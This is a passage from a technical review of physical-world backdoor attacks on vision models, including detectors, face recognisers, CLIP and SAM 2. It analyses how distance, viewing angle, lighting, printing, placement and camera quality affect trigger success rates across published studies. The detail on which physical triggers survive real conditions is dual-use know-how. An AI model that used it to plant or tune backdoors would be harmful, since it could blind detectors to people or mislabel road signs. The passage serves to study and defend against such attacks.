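| Distance | Real basketball | 54 | 96 | 98 | 87 | 41 | 75 |

All four fixed patterns worked well from the front and poorly from the side, and none worked at all in the farthest region. Zhang and colleagues reported the success rates as percentages to two decimal places. A single run of 100 frames can produce only whole percentages, so the reported rates may be averages over several runs.

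Every trigger, including the real ball, did worse in the nearest region than in the next one. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is that a trigger very close to the camera looks much larger than it did in training. The ASR fell when Liu and colleagues enlarged their trigger, too. The frame may also have cut off part of the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed pattern. A detector trained on only one version of a trigger learns to rely on that version, and a change of angle or distance alters it too much for the detector to recognise. They therefore used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add basketballs that looked slightly different to the training photographs. They argue that the detector then learned more general features of a basketball, which are still recognisable from other angles and distances.

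This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed both the test object and the training images. A ball has a circular outline from every side, so it is not foreshortened like a flat print. That alone should make the real ball more reliable at an angle. Its shape can't fully explain the angle results, however. The ball's success rate still fell from 92% to about 60% at the sides, perhaps because the seams or the background looked different.

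Size could account for much of the gap in the distance test. A standard basketball is about 24 cm across, but Zhang and colleagues give no size for the printed triggers. If the regions were centred on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m, the ball succeeded about as often at 4 m (87%) as the basketball picture did at 2 m (90%), and about as often at 5 m (41%) as the picture did at 3 m (40%). A print a little over half as wide as the ball would span about as many pixels at 2 and 3 m as the ball would at 4 and 5 m. The nearest regions do not fit this pattern, so size is probably not the only cause. Testing a real ball on the detector with the fixed pattern, or a print as wide as the ball on the other detector, would help to separate the effect of size from other causes.

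### Heads, curved surfaces and folds

Digital tests often rotate a trigger within the plane of the image, which changes the direction of its edges but keeps all of its parts visible and in proportion. Tilting the head towards one shoulder has the same effect. Turning the head to the side or nodding instead makes parts of the face narrower or shorter, hides some parts and brings others into view.

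The effect also depends on where the trigger is, so the angle of the head alone is not enough to predict what happens to it. For example, a sticker on the cheek might face 50 degrees to one side of the nose. When the person looks straight at the camera, the sticker appears about a third narrower than its full width. If the head turns 50 degrees one way, the sticker faces the camera and appears at full width. If it turns 40 degrees the other way, the sticker is edge-on to the camera and disappears from view. Glasses add another complication because the frame sits in front of the skin and shifts relative to the eyes as the head turns.

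On a curved surface, foreshortening varies across the trigger. A shirt on a torso is roughly a cylinder. If its radius is R and the camera is far away, a point at an angle φ from the centre line appears R sin φ away from that line. A print that reaches 40 degrees to either side of the centre appears at 92% of its true width from the front. After the wearer turns by 50 degrees, the print extends from 10 to 90 degrees and appears at 59% of its true width, with the half nearer the camera taking up 72% of the visible width. A flat print turned by 50 degrees would keep 64% of its width, and both halves would shrink almost equally.

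Folds are less regular. A crease can hide a strip from the middle of the print and bring the parts on either side together, and creases change as the wearer moves. Stretching or rotating a flat image cannot reproduce this. When the wearer's back is to the camera, a print on the chest is out of sight, and the detectors in the T-shirt videos of Ma and colleagues again detected the person in almost every frame.

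### Tests that varied distance or angle alone

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with smartphone videos of a T-shirt, using a picture of a face printed on it as the trigger. Success was generally higher at short distances and narrow angles, which agrees with the general pattern in *Detector Collapse*, where the trigger stood on its own.

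A more recent attack worked over a much wider range. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger, instead of a pattern. Their backdoored detectors either labelled the person a stop sign or drew no box around them. In one indoor video, the angle varied from −180° to 180° at a constant distance of 5.5 m. In another, the person faced the camera and the distance varied from 1 to 17 m. The table gives the ASR in per cent for each video.

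| What varied | Detector | Person labelled a stop sign | Person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, at 5.5 m | YOLOv3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Angle, at 5.5 m | YOLOv8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| Distance, head-on | YOLOv3 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Distance, head-on | YOLOv8 | 99.5 | 96.4 |

The lowest success rate in the distance video was 96.4% of 780 frames, which leaves about 28 failures, or half a second of film. Even if all of these came at the far end, where an average over the whole video could hide them, the attack would have failed only over the last 60 cm or so, assuming the person walked at a steady pace. The stop-sign figures are stronger evidence than the figures for missed people, because ordinary misses of a distant person may inflate the latter, while a detector without a backdoor would rarely call a person a stop sign.

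The trigger's size probably explains much of this result. An umbrella 1 m across at 17 m would be about 59 pixels wide in the example camera, almost the same as the 6 cm square at 1 m. An umbrella held overhead also looks similar from every side. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the stable spatial relation between the person and the umbrella, but they did not test a printed pattern of the same size, so their results are a poor guide to how far away a small sticker would work.

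In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a road sign at longer distances. Their trigger was a heart in fluorescent ink, made visible by an ultraviolet lamp, on a sign 60 cm wide. They tested two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When they varied only the distance between the camera and the sign, the ASR fell significantly beyond 20 m. They attribute this to the sign being too small in the image for accurate predictions, so the models may have had trouble with the sign itself as well as the trigger.

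Yuan and colleagues used a formula to fit the heart onto signs of different shapes. On a square sign, the heart is at most a sixth as wide as the sign, so at most 10 cm wide here. At 20 m, the example camera would record a 10 cm heart as 5 pixels wide, although a phone taking full-resolution photographs would record more pixels. Yuan and colleagues argue that the loss of range matters little, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. Whether the loss matters depends on the car's speed and on how its software combines successive frames. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 20 m in about 1.4 seconds, and it may already have read the sign correctly from farther away.

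Some of the most detailed measurements come from research on adversarial examples, which attack models without a backdoor. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports tests every 18 degrees around the full circle and every 2.5 m from 2.5 to 20 m. Across these ranges, the clothing evaded detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Its pattern was optimised on a three-dimensional model of the clothing, so the results do not apply to a backdoor triggered by a single print on the chest. The same measurement spacing would still suit backdoor tests, because it would show where a trigger stops working.

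*The Outline of Deception* (2025), another study of adversarial examples, tested patterns along the edges of printed road signs. Attack success fell with distance but was similar across the angles tested. The signs were printed on A4 paper, which is 21 cm wide, so a print at 5 m would look as small as a 60 cm sign at about 14 m. Tests with reduced copies can therefore underestimate the range of a full-size trigger unless the researchers convert the distances to their full-size equivalents.

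Backdoor studies have left several distances and angles untested. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 5 m, and Yuan and colleagues varied distance without a matching series of angles, so neither study shows how a flat trigger performs beyond 5 m when it is also turned away from the camera. The backdoor tests from 2025 used road signs or whole bodies, and none measured a trigger on a face at known head angles. They also did not vary camera height alone, although security cameras are often mounted above people. A camera 1.7 m above a shirt print and 1 m in front of it would view the print from about 60 degrees above, so the print would appear about half as tall.

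## Lighting, colour and printing

Distance and viewing angle determine how many pixels a trigger covers. The values of those pixels depend on the light, the trigger's surface and the camera's settings. A digitally stamped trigger can keep the same values in every image, while a printed one may look darker, paler or differently coloured from one photograph to the next.

### From light to pixel value

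For a single colour channel (red, green or blue), a simple model of a pixel value is

p = g(k × E × R)

E is the illumination, the amount of light that falls on the surface. R is the reflectance, the share of that light the surface reflects, from 0 for perfect black to 1 for perfect white. The exposure k combines the shutter time, the lens opening and the amplification of the sensor's signal. The function g is the camera's response, which turns the recorded light into a number from 0 to 255.

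Suppose the light part of a trigger reflects 80% of the light and the dark part reflects 20%. Let E = 100 and k = 2, and let the response only round the result and cap it at 255. The light part then has the value 2 × 100 × 0.8 = 160 and the dark part has the value 40, a ratio of 4. Halving the light on the whole trigger gives 80 and 20, and the ratio stays at 4 because k and E are the same for both parts and cancel out. Other changes alter the ratio.

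| Change | Light part | Dark part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| Half the light everywhere | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Shadow on the light part only, leaving a quarter of the light | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Glare that adds 60 to both parts | 220 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Four times the exposure | 255 (clipped from 640) | 160 | 1.6 |

The shadow gives the two parts different values of E, and in this example the pattern disappears. Glare is light that bounces off the surface without passing through the ink, so it adds about the same amount to light and dark areas. Clipping happens when a value exceeds the maximum the camera can record. A hundredth of the original light would give values of 1.6 and 0.4, which round to 2 and 0.

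Coloured light affects the three channels differently. For example, a trigger might have a red half that reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue, and a blue half that reflects 80% of blue light and 10% of red and green. Under white light, the halves might have RGB values of (160, 20, 20) and (20, 20, 160), so both average 67. An orange lamp might supply as much red as the white light, but only 60% as much green and 10% as much blue. The values then become (160, 12, 2) and (20, 12, 16), with averages of 58 and 16. The ratio between the halves is unchanged within each channel, but the red half is now 3.6 times as bright as the blue half on average.

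Real cameras also apply a tone curve, which usually brightens dark areas. If the curve raises every value to the power 1/2.2, a common approximation, the ratio of 4 becomes 1.9 at every light level. With curves of other shapes, the ratio stays only roughly constant as the light level changes.

A backdoor may fail even if the ratio is unchanged, because halving the light reduces the difference between the two parts from 120 to 60, and a filter with a fixed threshold may no longer respond. In digital tests by Li and colleagues, however, the patch still worked when the brightness of the whole image changed by up to 40%.

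### Automatic exposure and white balance

Automatic exposure changes k to keep the picture at a medium brightness. If the light halves everywhere, the camera can double the exposure, and the trigger's values return to 160 and 40. But a longer shutter time increases motion blur, and more amplification makes noise more visible. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root. This variation is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and about 10% for one that collects 100.

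The camera sets the exposure for the whole scene, which may not suit the trigger. Suppose a person fills a fifth of the frame in front of an equally bright wall. If the wall becomes ten times brighter, perhaps because someone opens a blind, the average brightness rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times its old value. A camera that keeps the average constant divides the exposure by 8.2, so the light and dark parts of a trigger on the person's shirt drop from brightness levels of 160 and 40 to about 20 and 5. The ratio is still 4, but the two parts are now only 15 levels apart, and noise or compression can hide the pattern. A dark background makes the camera raise the exposure, which can clip the light part. Cameras that measure brightness mainly at faces, or combine several exposures, reduce both problems.

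White balance removes the tint of the light by multiplying each colour channel by its own factor. For the orange lamp, the right factors are 1 for red, 1.67 for green and 10 for blue. In the simple model, they restore the trigger's original colours exactly, but they also multiply the noise in the blue channel by ten.

The camera has to estimate these factors from the picture. One simple method assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey, so a large coloured surface can make its estimate wrong. If a blue wall brings the average to (80, 100, 160), the method multiplies red by 1.25 and blue by 0.625. A grey area of the trigger then changes from (100, 100, 100) to (125, 100, 63), which is orange. A single set of factors also can't correct the colours when daylight falls on one side of the trigger and lamplight on the other.

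### Tests that changed only the light

Yuan and colleagues varied only the ambient light in their road-sign test. The camera and the ultraviolet lamp that makes the fluorescent heart glow were both 5 m from the sign. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for one detector and two vision-language models.

| Ambient light (lux) | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
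| 300 | 100 | 100 | 97.1 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| 2,000 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| 3,000 | 88.5 | 90.4 | 83.7 |

More ambient light made this trigger less reliable, which fits the model. The glow adds a fixed amount of light, while the sign reflects more as its surroundings get brighter. If the glow equals the light the sign reflects at 1,000 lux, the heart is twice as bright as the bare sign at 1,000 lux but only 1.33 times as bright at 3,000 lux. A weaker ultraviolet lamp also reduced success. With YOLOv11, another detector, the ASR fell from 96.2% at 120 watts to 83.7% at 40 watts.

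Yuan and colleagues also compared types of weather. Across the four models, the ASR was 96 to 100% under cloud, 91 to 96% in sun, 89 to 93% in rain and 88 to 92% in fog. They attribute the losses in rain and fog to poor visibility. The result in sun is harder to explain. Direct sunlight usually reaches tens of thousands of lux, yet all three models in the table had a higher ASR on a sunny day than at 3,000 lux, possibly because the sign stood in shade.

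*LaserGuider* (2024) describes laser triggers on traffic signs that had no effect because they were too bright or too dim in the photograph. In another failure, an overexposed blue laser mark resembled the slanted arrow on a different sign, and the model predicted that sign instead of the one the attacker chose.

Poor light also makes the ordinary task harder. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), which tested mud and traffic cones as triggers in road scenes, one lane detector's clean accuracy was 84.8% in normal light, 82.1% in shadow and 77.4% at night. A night-time attack success rate should therefore be compared with a night-time baseline without the trigger, especially if any error counts as a success. Cones worked better than mud at night, by up to 5%, probably because they were easier to see.

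### What a printer changes

A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut. *Digital Color Imaging* explains that gamuts differ widely between devices and that software has to replace any colour outside the printer's gamut. Choosing the nearest available colour or compressing all the colours to fit is usually unsatisfactory.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the results with the colours they had requested. The median error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, on which a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. One colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Mean chroma, which measures how far a colour is from grey, fell 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7. These figures include any scanner error and apply to one combination of printer and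 material.

As a rough example, suppose a red with pixel values (200, 50, 50) moves halfway towards a grey of (100, 100, 100). It becomes (150, 75, 75), and the ratio of red to green falls from 4 to 2. A model that learned the original red from stamped images now receives a different colour, even in perfect light.

Shrestha and colleagues studied adversarial patterns on vehicle roofs, seen from the air, and their results show that duller colours do not always weaken an attack. They optimised one pattern with evenly spaced digital colours and another with only the colours their printer could produce. In simulation, the printable pattern was clearly more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, but it was less effective against two of four detectors. Optimisation can adapt an adversarial pattern to the available colours, but a backdoored model has already learned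 its trigger. For a backdoor, the mismatch between the stamped and printed colours may therefore matter more than the loss of saturation.

They also put printed patterns on model cars and photographed each car with and without the pattern from the same position, with the same light and automatic exposure. None of the attacks succeeded. The test was so small that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% they had measured in simulation. At the usual 95% confidence level, that limit corresponds to 21 trials without a success. The paired photographs are a good control, but this test can't show whether printing weakened the attack.

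Printers also soften edges, because ink spreads and the image consists of small dots. This matters less as the camera moves away. With the example camera from the section on distance, one pixel covers 1 mm at 1 m, so an edge smeared over 0.3 mm is hardly visible. Once the frame is shrunk to 416 pixels, one pixel covers about 4.6 mm. A colour error, however, remains at any distance where the camera can still detect the colour.

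Glare depends on the paper's finish. Glossy paper reflects lamps and windows in a narrow range of directions, so a small tilt can move a white highlight onto or off the trigger. Outside the highlight, blacks are deep and colours are strong. Matt paper spreads the surface reflection over many directions, which avoids bright highlights but makes dark areas slightly paler from every viewing angle.

### Printed stickers on fruit and packaging

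*BadCLIP++* compares six backdoor attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The researchers printed each attack's trigger as a sticker with conventional equipment, such as a commercial laser printer, and stuck the triggers on more than ten kinds of objects, including apples, pears, oranges, watermelons, cabbages, dishes, laundry detergent and food packages. They photographed the objects with two phones, an iPhone 15 and a Mate 70, and gave the unedited pictures to the models they had trained on stamped triggers.

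The researchers deliberately rotated and slightly bent the stickers, varied the distance, angle and lighting, combined different objects, and partly covered some of the stickers. The printer also introduced small errors. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Attack | Stamped trigger | Photographed sticker |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0 | 17.9 |
| TrojVQA | 98.3 | 16.0 |
| VLTrojan | 2.7 | 0.0 |
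| BadEncoder | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| *BadCLIP++* | 99.99 | 65.0 |

Four of the five older attacks worked well on image files but rarely or never with stickers. The fifth, VLTrojan, failed even on image files. The new attack uses a pattern resembling a QR code, and its success rate fell by 35 percentage points with stickers. Its creators credit the pattern and their training method for its better performance, but acknowledge that it is still sensitive to viewing angle, light and partial covering.

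The test does not separate the effect of printing from the other factors. It has no condition in which a flat, fully visible sticker faces the camera in even light, and none in which the triggers are digitally stamped onto the same photographs. The digital and physical tests also used different images. With the new attack, the model's clean accuracy was 58.9% in the digital test and 75.2% in the physical one, so the photographed objects were easier to recognise.

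The results still limit how much printing could have reduced the new attack's success. Every sticker was printed, and the attack succeeded in 65% of cases despite all the other disturbances. If those disturbances only made success less likely, printing alone lowered the success rate by at most 35 percentage points. For an attack that dropped to zero, printing could have caused anywhere from almost none to all of the loss. If the QR-style code is black and white like an ordinary QR code, it avoids most of the gamut problem, and its result would be weak evidence of how well a colourful trigger survives printing.

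The written descriptions of individual photographs are also inconclusive. According to them, BadCLIP's sticker worked from some viewpoints but was vulnerable to covering and lighting, yet its measured success rate was zero.

To isolate the effect of printing, a tester could pair each photograph of a flat print with a stamped copy in the same place and light. Any difference would come from the print and its passage through the camera. Pasquini and Böhme's webcam test used a similar pairing, and both versions had similar success rates.

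### A blue T-shirt in seven settings

Ma and colleagues avoided the printing problem by training on photographs of the real trigger, the blue T-shirt with the cartoon bear. They filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors and took 502 poisoned images from the footage, about 3% of the training set. Another 50 images showed the shirt under difficult conditions such as poor light and long distances. No one who wore the shirt in the test videos appeared in the training images.

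The test set contains 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, all filmed with an iPhone 11. Ma and colleagues labelled the lighting in 17 of them as normal indoor light, normal sunshine, backlight, low light or bright sunshine, sometimes with two labels for one video. The other two show an indoor crowd in poor light. One of the 17, the clip of people walking away from the camera at the entrance to an underground car park, does not count as an attack.

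The table gives the average ASR in per cent. The averages for Faster R-CNN come from its results for the individual videos.

| Scene (videos) | Light | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor (3) | Normal indoor | 1–2 m | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 89.2 |
| Corridor (1) | Normal indoor, backlight | 0–5 m | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
| Rotating camera (1) | Normal indoor | 0–1 m | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.4 |
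| Open outdoor (5) | Normal sunshine | 0–7 m | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Car park entrance (3) | Sunshine, low light | 0–8 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basketball court (3) | Normal and bright sunshine | 1–10 m | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 88.5 |
| Indoor crowd (2) | Poor indoor light | Under 4 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The figures for Faster R-CNN assume an attacker who can control the training as well as poison images. This detector first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Poisoned images alone gave an average ASR of only 14.3%, so Ma and colleagues also changed how the detector learned.

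They conclude that distance and lighting matter most, because both affect how clearly the camera captures the shirt. Their evidence for lighting is that the attack generally worked better outdoors than indoors. This was true for the two YOLO detectors, but the attack worked slightly better indoors against CenterNet, and the indoor and outdoor scenes differed in more than lighting.

In two of the three indoor videos, the wearer turned on the spot, by about 150 degrees in one and in a full circle in the other. YOLOv3 had an ASR of 88.6% and 82.9% in these videos and 100% in the third, where the wearer faced the camera. Its failures in the first two add up to about two seconds of film at 60 frames per second. The light has the same label in all three videos, and the viewing angle could explain the failures at least as well as the light. YOLOv4, by contrast, had its worst indoor result, 87.4%,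 in the third video, in which the wearer stood up and sat down again about 1 m from the camera.

The indoor figures may understate the effect of turning. CenterNet reached 100% in the video with the full circle, although Ma and colleagues write that the detectors found the wearer whenever the bear was out of view. They presumably left those frames out of the count.

The darkest scenes give little evidence that lighting was decisive. In the car park videos, people walk up a ramp from darkness into daylight, so the shirt is farthest away when the light is worst. All four detectors still reached 100%. They also reached 100% with the indoor crowd in poor light, where the wearer stayed within 4 m and turned by no more than 10 degrees. Ordinary failures to detect a person in the dark probably don't explain the car park results, because in the clip of people walking away with the bear hidden, the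 person in the blue shirt went undetected in only 5 of 661 frames.

Distance had no consistent effect either. On the basketball court, at up to 10 m, YOLOv3 and CenterNet reached 100%. Faster R-CNN had its lowest average there, 88.5%, but its average indoors at 1 to 2 m was nearly the same. These results are weak evidence of how a small sticker would perform at the same distances, because a T-shirt is a larger trigger. At 10 m, a T-shirt 50 cm wide would be 50 pixels wide in the example camera's frame, or about 11 after the frame is shrunk.

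Ma and colleagues do not rank the factors consistently. When discussing the basketball court in their 2022 preprint, they call angle and lighting more important and say that the attack is robust to distance. The best support for their main conclusion comes from a separate comparison, in which YOLOv3 did worse in several dark or distant scenes before they added the 50 extra training images.

The three attack videos at the car park have the same labels for light, distance and angle, but when Ma and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with poisoned images alone, the ASR in these videos was 89.2%, 80.8% and 5.2%. Some unlabelled difference, perhaps in movement, background or exact brightness, changed the ASR by more than the gap between any two scene averages in the table. Filming one motionless wearer while dimming the lamps in measured steps would test lighting better.

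Zhao and colleagues used similar lighting labels in their tests with a person under an umbrella. In four videos covering indoor light, a backlit corridor, shade and strong sun, the ASR was at least 99.6% for two detectors. The trigger is the umbrella's position relative to the person, so changes in surface colour should matter less than for a printed pattern. Distance also varied in all four videos and angle in two, so the results do not isolate the effect of light.

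## Placement, occlusion and camera quality

A trigger that is large, well lit and directly facing the camera can still fail because it is in the wrong place. The best evidence comes from face recognition, where Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing seven everyday objects and also degraded the photographs to imitate poor cameras. There is much less evidence on triggers partly covered by hair, a hand or another object.

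### Seven objects on ten faces

The dataset has 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one. The triggers were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

Wenger and colleagues started with VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet networks that could already recognise faces. They gave each a new last layer to identify the ten volunteers and retrained only the last two layers. A quarter of the training images showed the trigger and were labelled as the target person. Software randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, so the trigger's position and angle varied.

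The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Both are averages over ten models, each with a different volunteer as the target.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 (98) | 98 (90) | 96 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 94 (99) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (92) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (93) |
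| White tape | 98 (98) | 95 (97) | 81 (94) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 99 (100) | 98 (94) |
| Earrings | 69 (92) | 58 (89) | 85 (63) |

On VGG16, six objects triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time, and the earrings did so 69% of the time. The earrings seem to work better on DenseNet, but that model also misidentified more than a third of the people without a trigger, which a buyer would notice. Poisoning 40% of the training set raised the earrings' success rate on VGG16 to 80% but lowered clean accuracy to 75%.

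White tape was the next weakest object. Another test used a set of 75 people, including the ten volunteers, and the attacker could poison only the volunteers' photographs. The tape had an ASR of 68% and the dots had 85%, while the sunglasses, bandana and tattoos stayed at 97% or more. The sunglasses and bandana also exceeded 95% in models with up to 500 people.

### Why the earrings failed

The earrings could have failed because of their size, their appearance or their location. Wenger and colleagues thought size unlikely, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. They then looked at where the network found its evidence, using class activation maps. In its basic form, such a map is a weighted sum:

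A(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁(x, y) is the response of the first filter in the last convolutional layer at position (x, y), and w₁ is how strongly that filter counts towards the chosen class. A high value of A means the part of the image at that position contributed a lot to the answer. In a model with an earring backdoor, the maps highlighted facial features whether or not the person wore earrings.

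A map shows where the evidence came from, but not whether an earring would work better elsewhere. To test this, the researchers edited images to place the earring at different angles and distances from the centre of the face. For each position they trained three new models, each with a different target person. The average ASR fell as the earring moved away from the centre. The earring was the same throughout, so its appearance can't explain the decline.

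Finally, they compared three objects on and off the face. They edited the earring into the middle of the face and moved the sunglasses and bandana to the neck, then retrained the models for each placement.

| Network | Object | ASR on face | ASR off face | Clean accuracy on face | Clean accuracy off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Earrings | 99 | 69 | 100 | 91 |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98 | 72 | 100 | 93 |
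| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99 | 81 | 100 | 90 |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98 | 58 | 85 | 88 |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99 | 88 | 100 | 66 |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100 | 73 | 100 | 78 |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 100 | 86 | 93 | 63 |
| DenseNet | Bandana | 98 | 95 | 94 | 64 |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95 | 100 | 98 | 82 |

On VGG16, the attack success rate for the same sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when they were moved off the face, and the rate for the earring rose to 99% when it was in the middle of the face. Part of the earring's gain may have come from the edited earring always being visible, whereas hair or a turned head can hide a real one. The test that moved the earring step by step avoids this problem.

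Because of the retraining, these figures measure how well a model can learn a trigger in a given place, not how well the trigger works after it is moved. If a model learned sunglasses worn on the eyes as the trigger, hanging them from a collar would probably work less well, since the model would never have seen them there.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are off the face, whatever the object, but the DenseNet results only partly support this. The bandana still reached 95% off the face, and the sunglasses did better there than on the face. Clean accuracy fell, however, and the researchers found that a backdoored model tended to identify people without a trigger as the target. They think the model had linked some facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target.

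Such errors raise a model's ASR without any trigger, which is normally about 10% with ten people. The DenseNet model with the bandana at the neck had a 36% error rate without the trigger. If the model chose the target in all those errors, this baseline ASR would be 46%, so the trigger might account for only about half of the 95%. For the sunglasses, the same calculation gives at most 28%, far below 100%, so DenseNet clearly learned to recognise them off the face. DenseNet's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also a thousand times higher than VGG16's.

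### Position and the features a model uses

The training method probably explains much of the effect. The researchers froze the early layers, so the backdoor had to use visual features that a face recogniser already extracts. A face recogniser has to detect small differences around the eyes, nose and mouth, but gains little from detecting earrings and collars, which change from one photograph of a person to the next. A dot or tattoo near the eyes, nose or mouth changes features that the last layers already rely on, while the same object beside the ear may barely change them.

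A trigger on the face can also hide features that identify the person. For example, if the face adds 10 points to the score for the right name and the trigger adds 7 to the score for the target, the network picks the right name. The network would pick the target instead if the trigger also covered the eyes and reduced the face's contribution to 5. Hiding the face helps but isn't essential, because the dots and tattoos hide very little and still reached 95% or more on all three networks.

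Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested a different kind of attack on a second set of 21,238 photographs, which show ten other volunteers with seven accessories as triggers. The attacker adds faint noise to photographs of the target person, computed so that training on them teaches the model to react to the accessory. These poisoned images have correct labels and contain no visible trigger. The attack is meant to work for one particular wearer. The table gives the ASR in per cent for two pairs of wearer and target.

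| Accessory | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 93.7 | 58.5 |
| Fake beard | 71.1 | 97.8 |
| Hat | 62.8 | 19.7 |
| Sunglasses | 46.6 | 25.3 |
| Earrings | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| Headband | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Sticker | 0.0 | 65.1 |

Earrings were weak again, and the mask and beard, which cover the lower face, were the most reliable. But the hat worked better than the sunglasses in the first pair, and the sticker went from useless to fairly effective when the people changed, so location alone doesn't predict the result. Dao and colleagues say it matters whether the trigger hides important features of the wearer and whether it resembles natural features of the target.

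The effect of hiding a wearer's identifying features was tested with two wearers and one target. A model without a backdoor had a loss of 0.69 on photographs of the first wearer with the trigger and 0.004 on those of the second, so the trigger hid much more of what identified the first. The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time for the first wearer and 86.8% for the second. This is consistent with attacks working better when the trigger hides more of those features, but two people are too few to establish a rule.

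Outside face recognition, a trigger's position can matter less. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) attacked SAM 2, a Meta model that outlines an object throughout a video after the user points to it. The backdoor makes the outline disappear. When the user marked the object with a single point, the ASR was between 93% and 95% whether the trigger was stamped in a corner, in the centre or at a random place. The attack trains the image encoder, which extracts visual features, to represent frames with the trigger differently. After this training, the encoder's attention peaked at the trigger. This supports the idea that the fixed early layers limited the earring triggers.

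There is little evidence on placement from photographed objects other than faces. Ma and colleagues published one picture of a volunteer wearing the bear T-shirt back to front and still evading the detector. *BadCLIP++* reports that, in its sticker test, the printed BadNets trigger worked much less well when the object was off-centre or the sticker was at an angle, but it does not give separate rates for the two.

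### Blur, noise, compression and low resolution

A poor camera can damage a trigger in several ways, and each has a different effect on its pixels.

Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. A mild blur might replace each pixel's value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's value. In a row of one-pixel stripes with values of 200 and 50, every pixel becomes 125 and the pattern disappears. If the stripes are ten pixels wide, only the two edge pixels of each stripe change.

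Noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and averaging over n pixels reduces it by a factor of √n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 60, the standard deviation of the average is 20 for a 3-by-3 patch and only 1.2 for a 50-by-50 patch.

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the fine ones most heavily. At high compression, a block may keep little except its average colour. A trigger that spans dozens of blocks keeps its outline, but one that fits inside a single block may be reduced to a slight tint.

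Low resolution has the same effect as distance: the trigger covers fewer pixels.

Wenger and colleagues tested three of these losses by processing their test photographs, leaving the models unchanged:

- Gaussian blur, which averages the pixels around each point and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The kernel, the area included in the average, was 1 to 40 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide.
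- JPEG compression on a scale from 1 (least) to 39 (heavy).
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 60.

The sunglasses and bandana, the largest objects, kept a high ASR even where image damage noticeably lowered clean accuracy. For some smaller objects, ASR and clean accuracy declined together. Poor image quality is therefore a weak defence, because damage severe enough to disable the backdoor usually makes the face recogniser unreliable too.

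Size explains part of the advantage. A 40-pixel blur kernel mixes the surroundings into the outer 20 pixels on each side of an object, which leaves a 60-pixel strip unmixed in the middle of an object 100 pixels wide but nothing unmixed in a sticker 20 pixels wide. The sunglasses and bandana also cover much of the face, so a blurred face may offer even less evidence for the right name. The tests do not separate these two explanations.

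These photographs already had real camera noise and compression, but the damage the researchers added was artificial. In a small test closer to normal use, Wenger and colleagues used an iPhone 11 to film some of the volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and a program cropped the faces from the video. The ASR was 95%. The same test would be useful for the dots or the tape, which are more likely to suffer from poor image quality.

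*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* covers more kinds of damage, all simulated on a stamped trigger. The table gives the ASR in per cent when the user marks the object with a point or a box.

| Change | Point | Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Noise in the whole frame | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| JPEG, quality 5 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
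| Low resolution | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| Trigger at half size | 76.4 | 75.9 |
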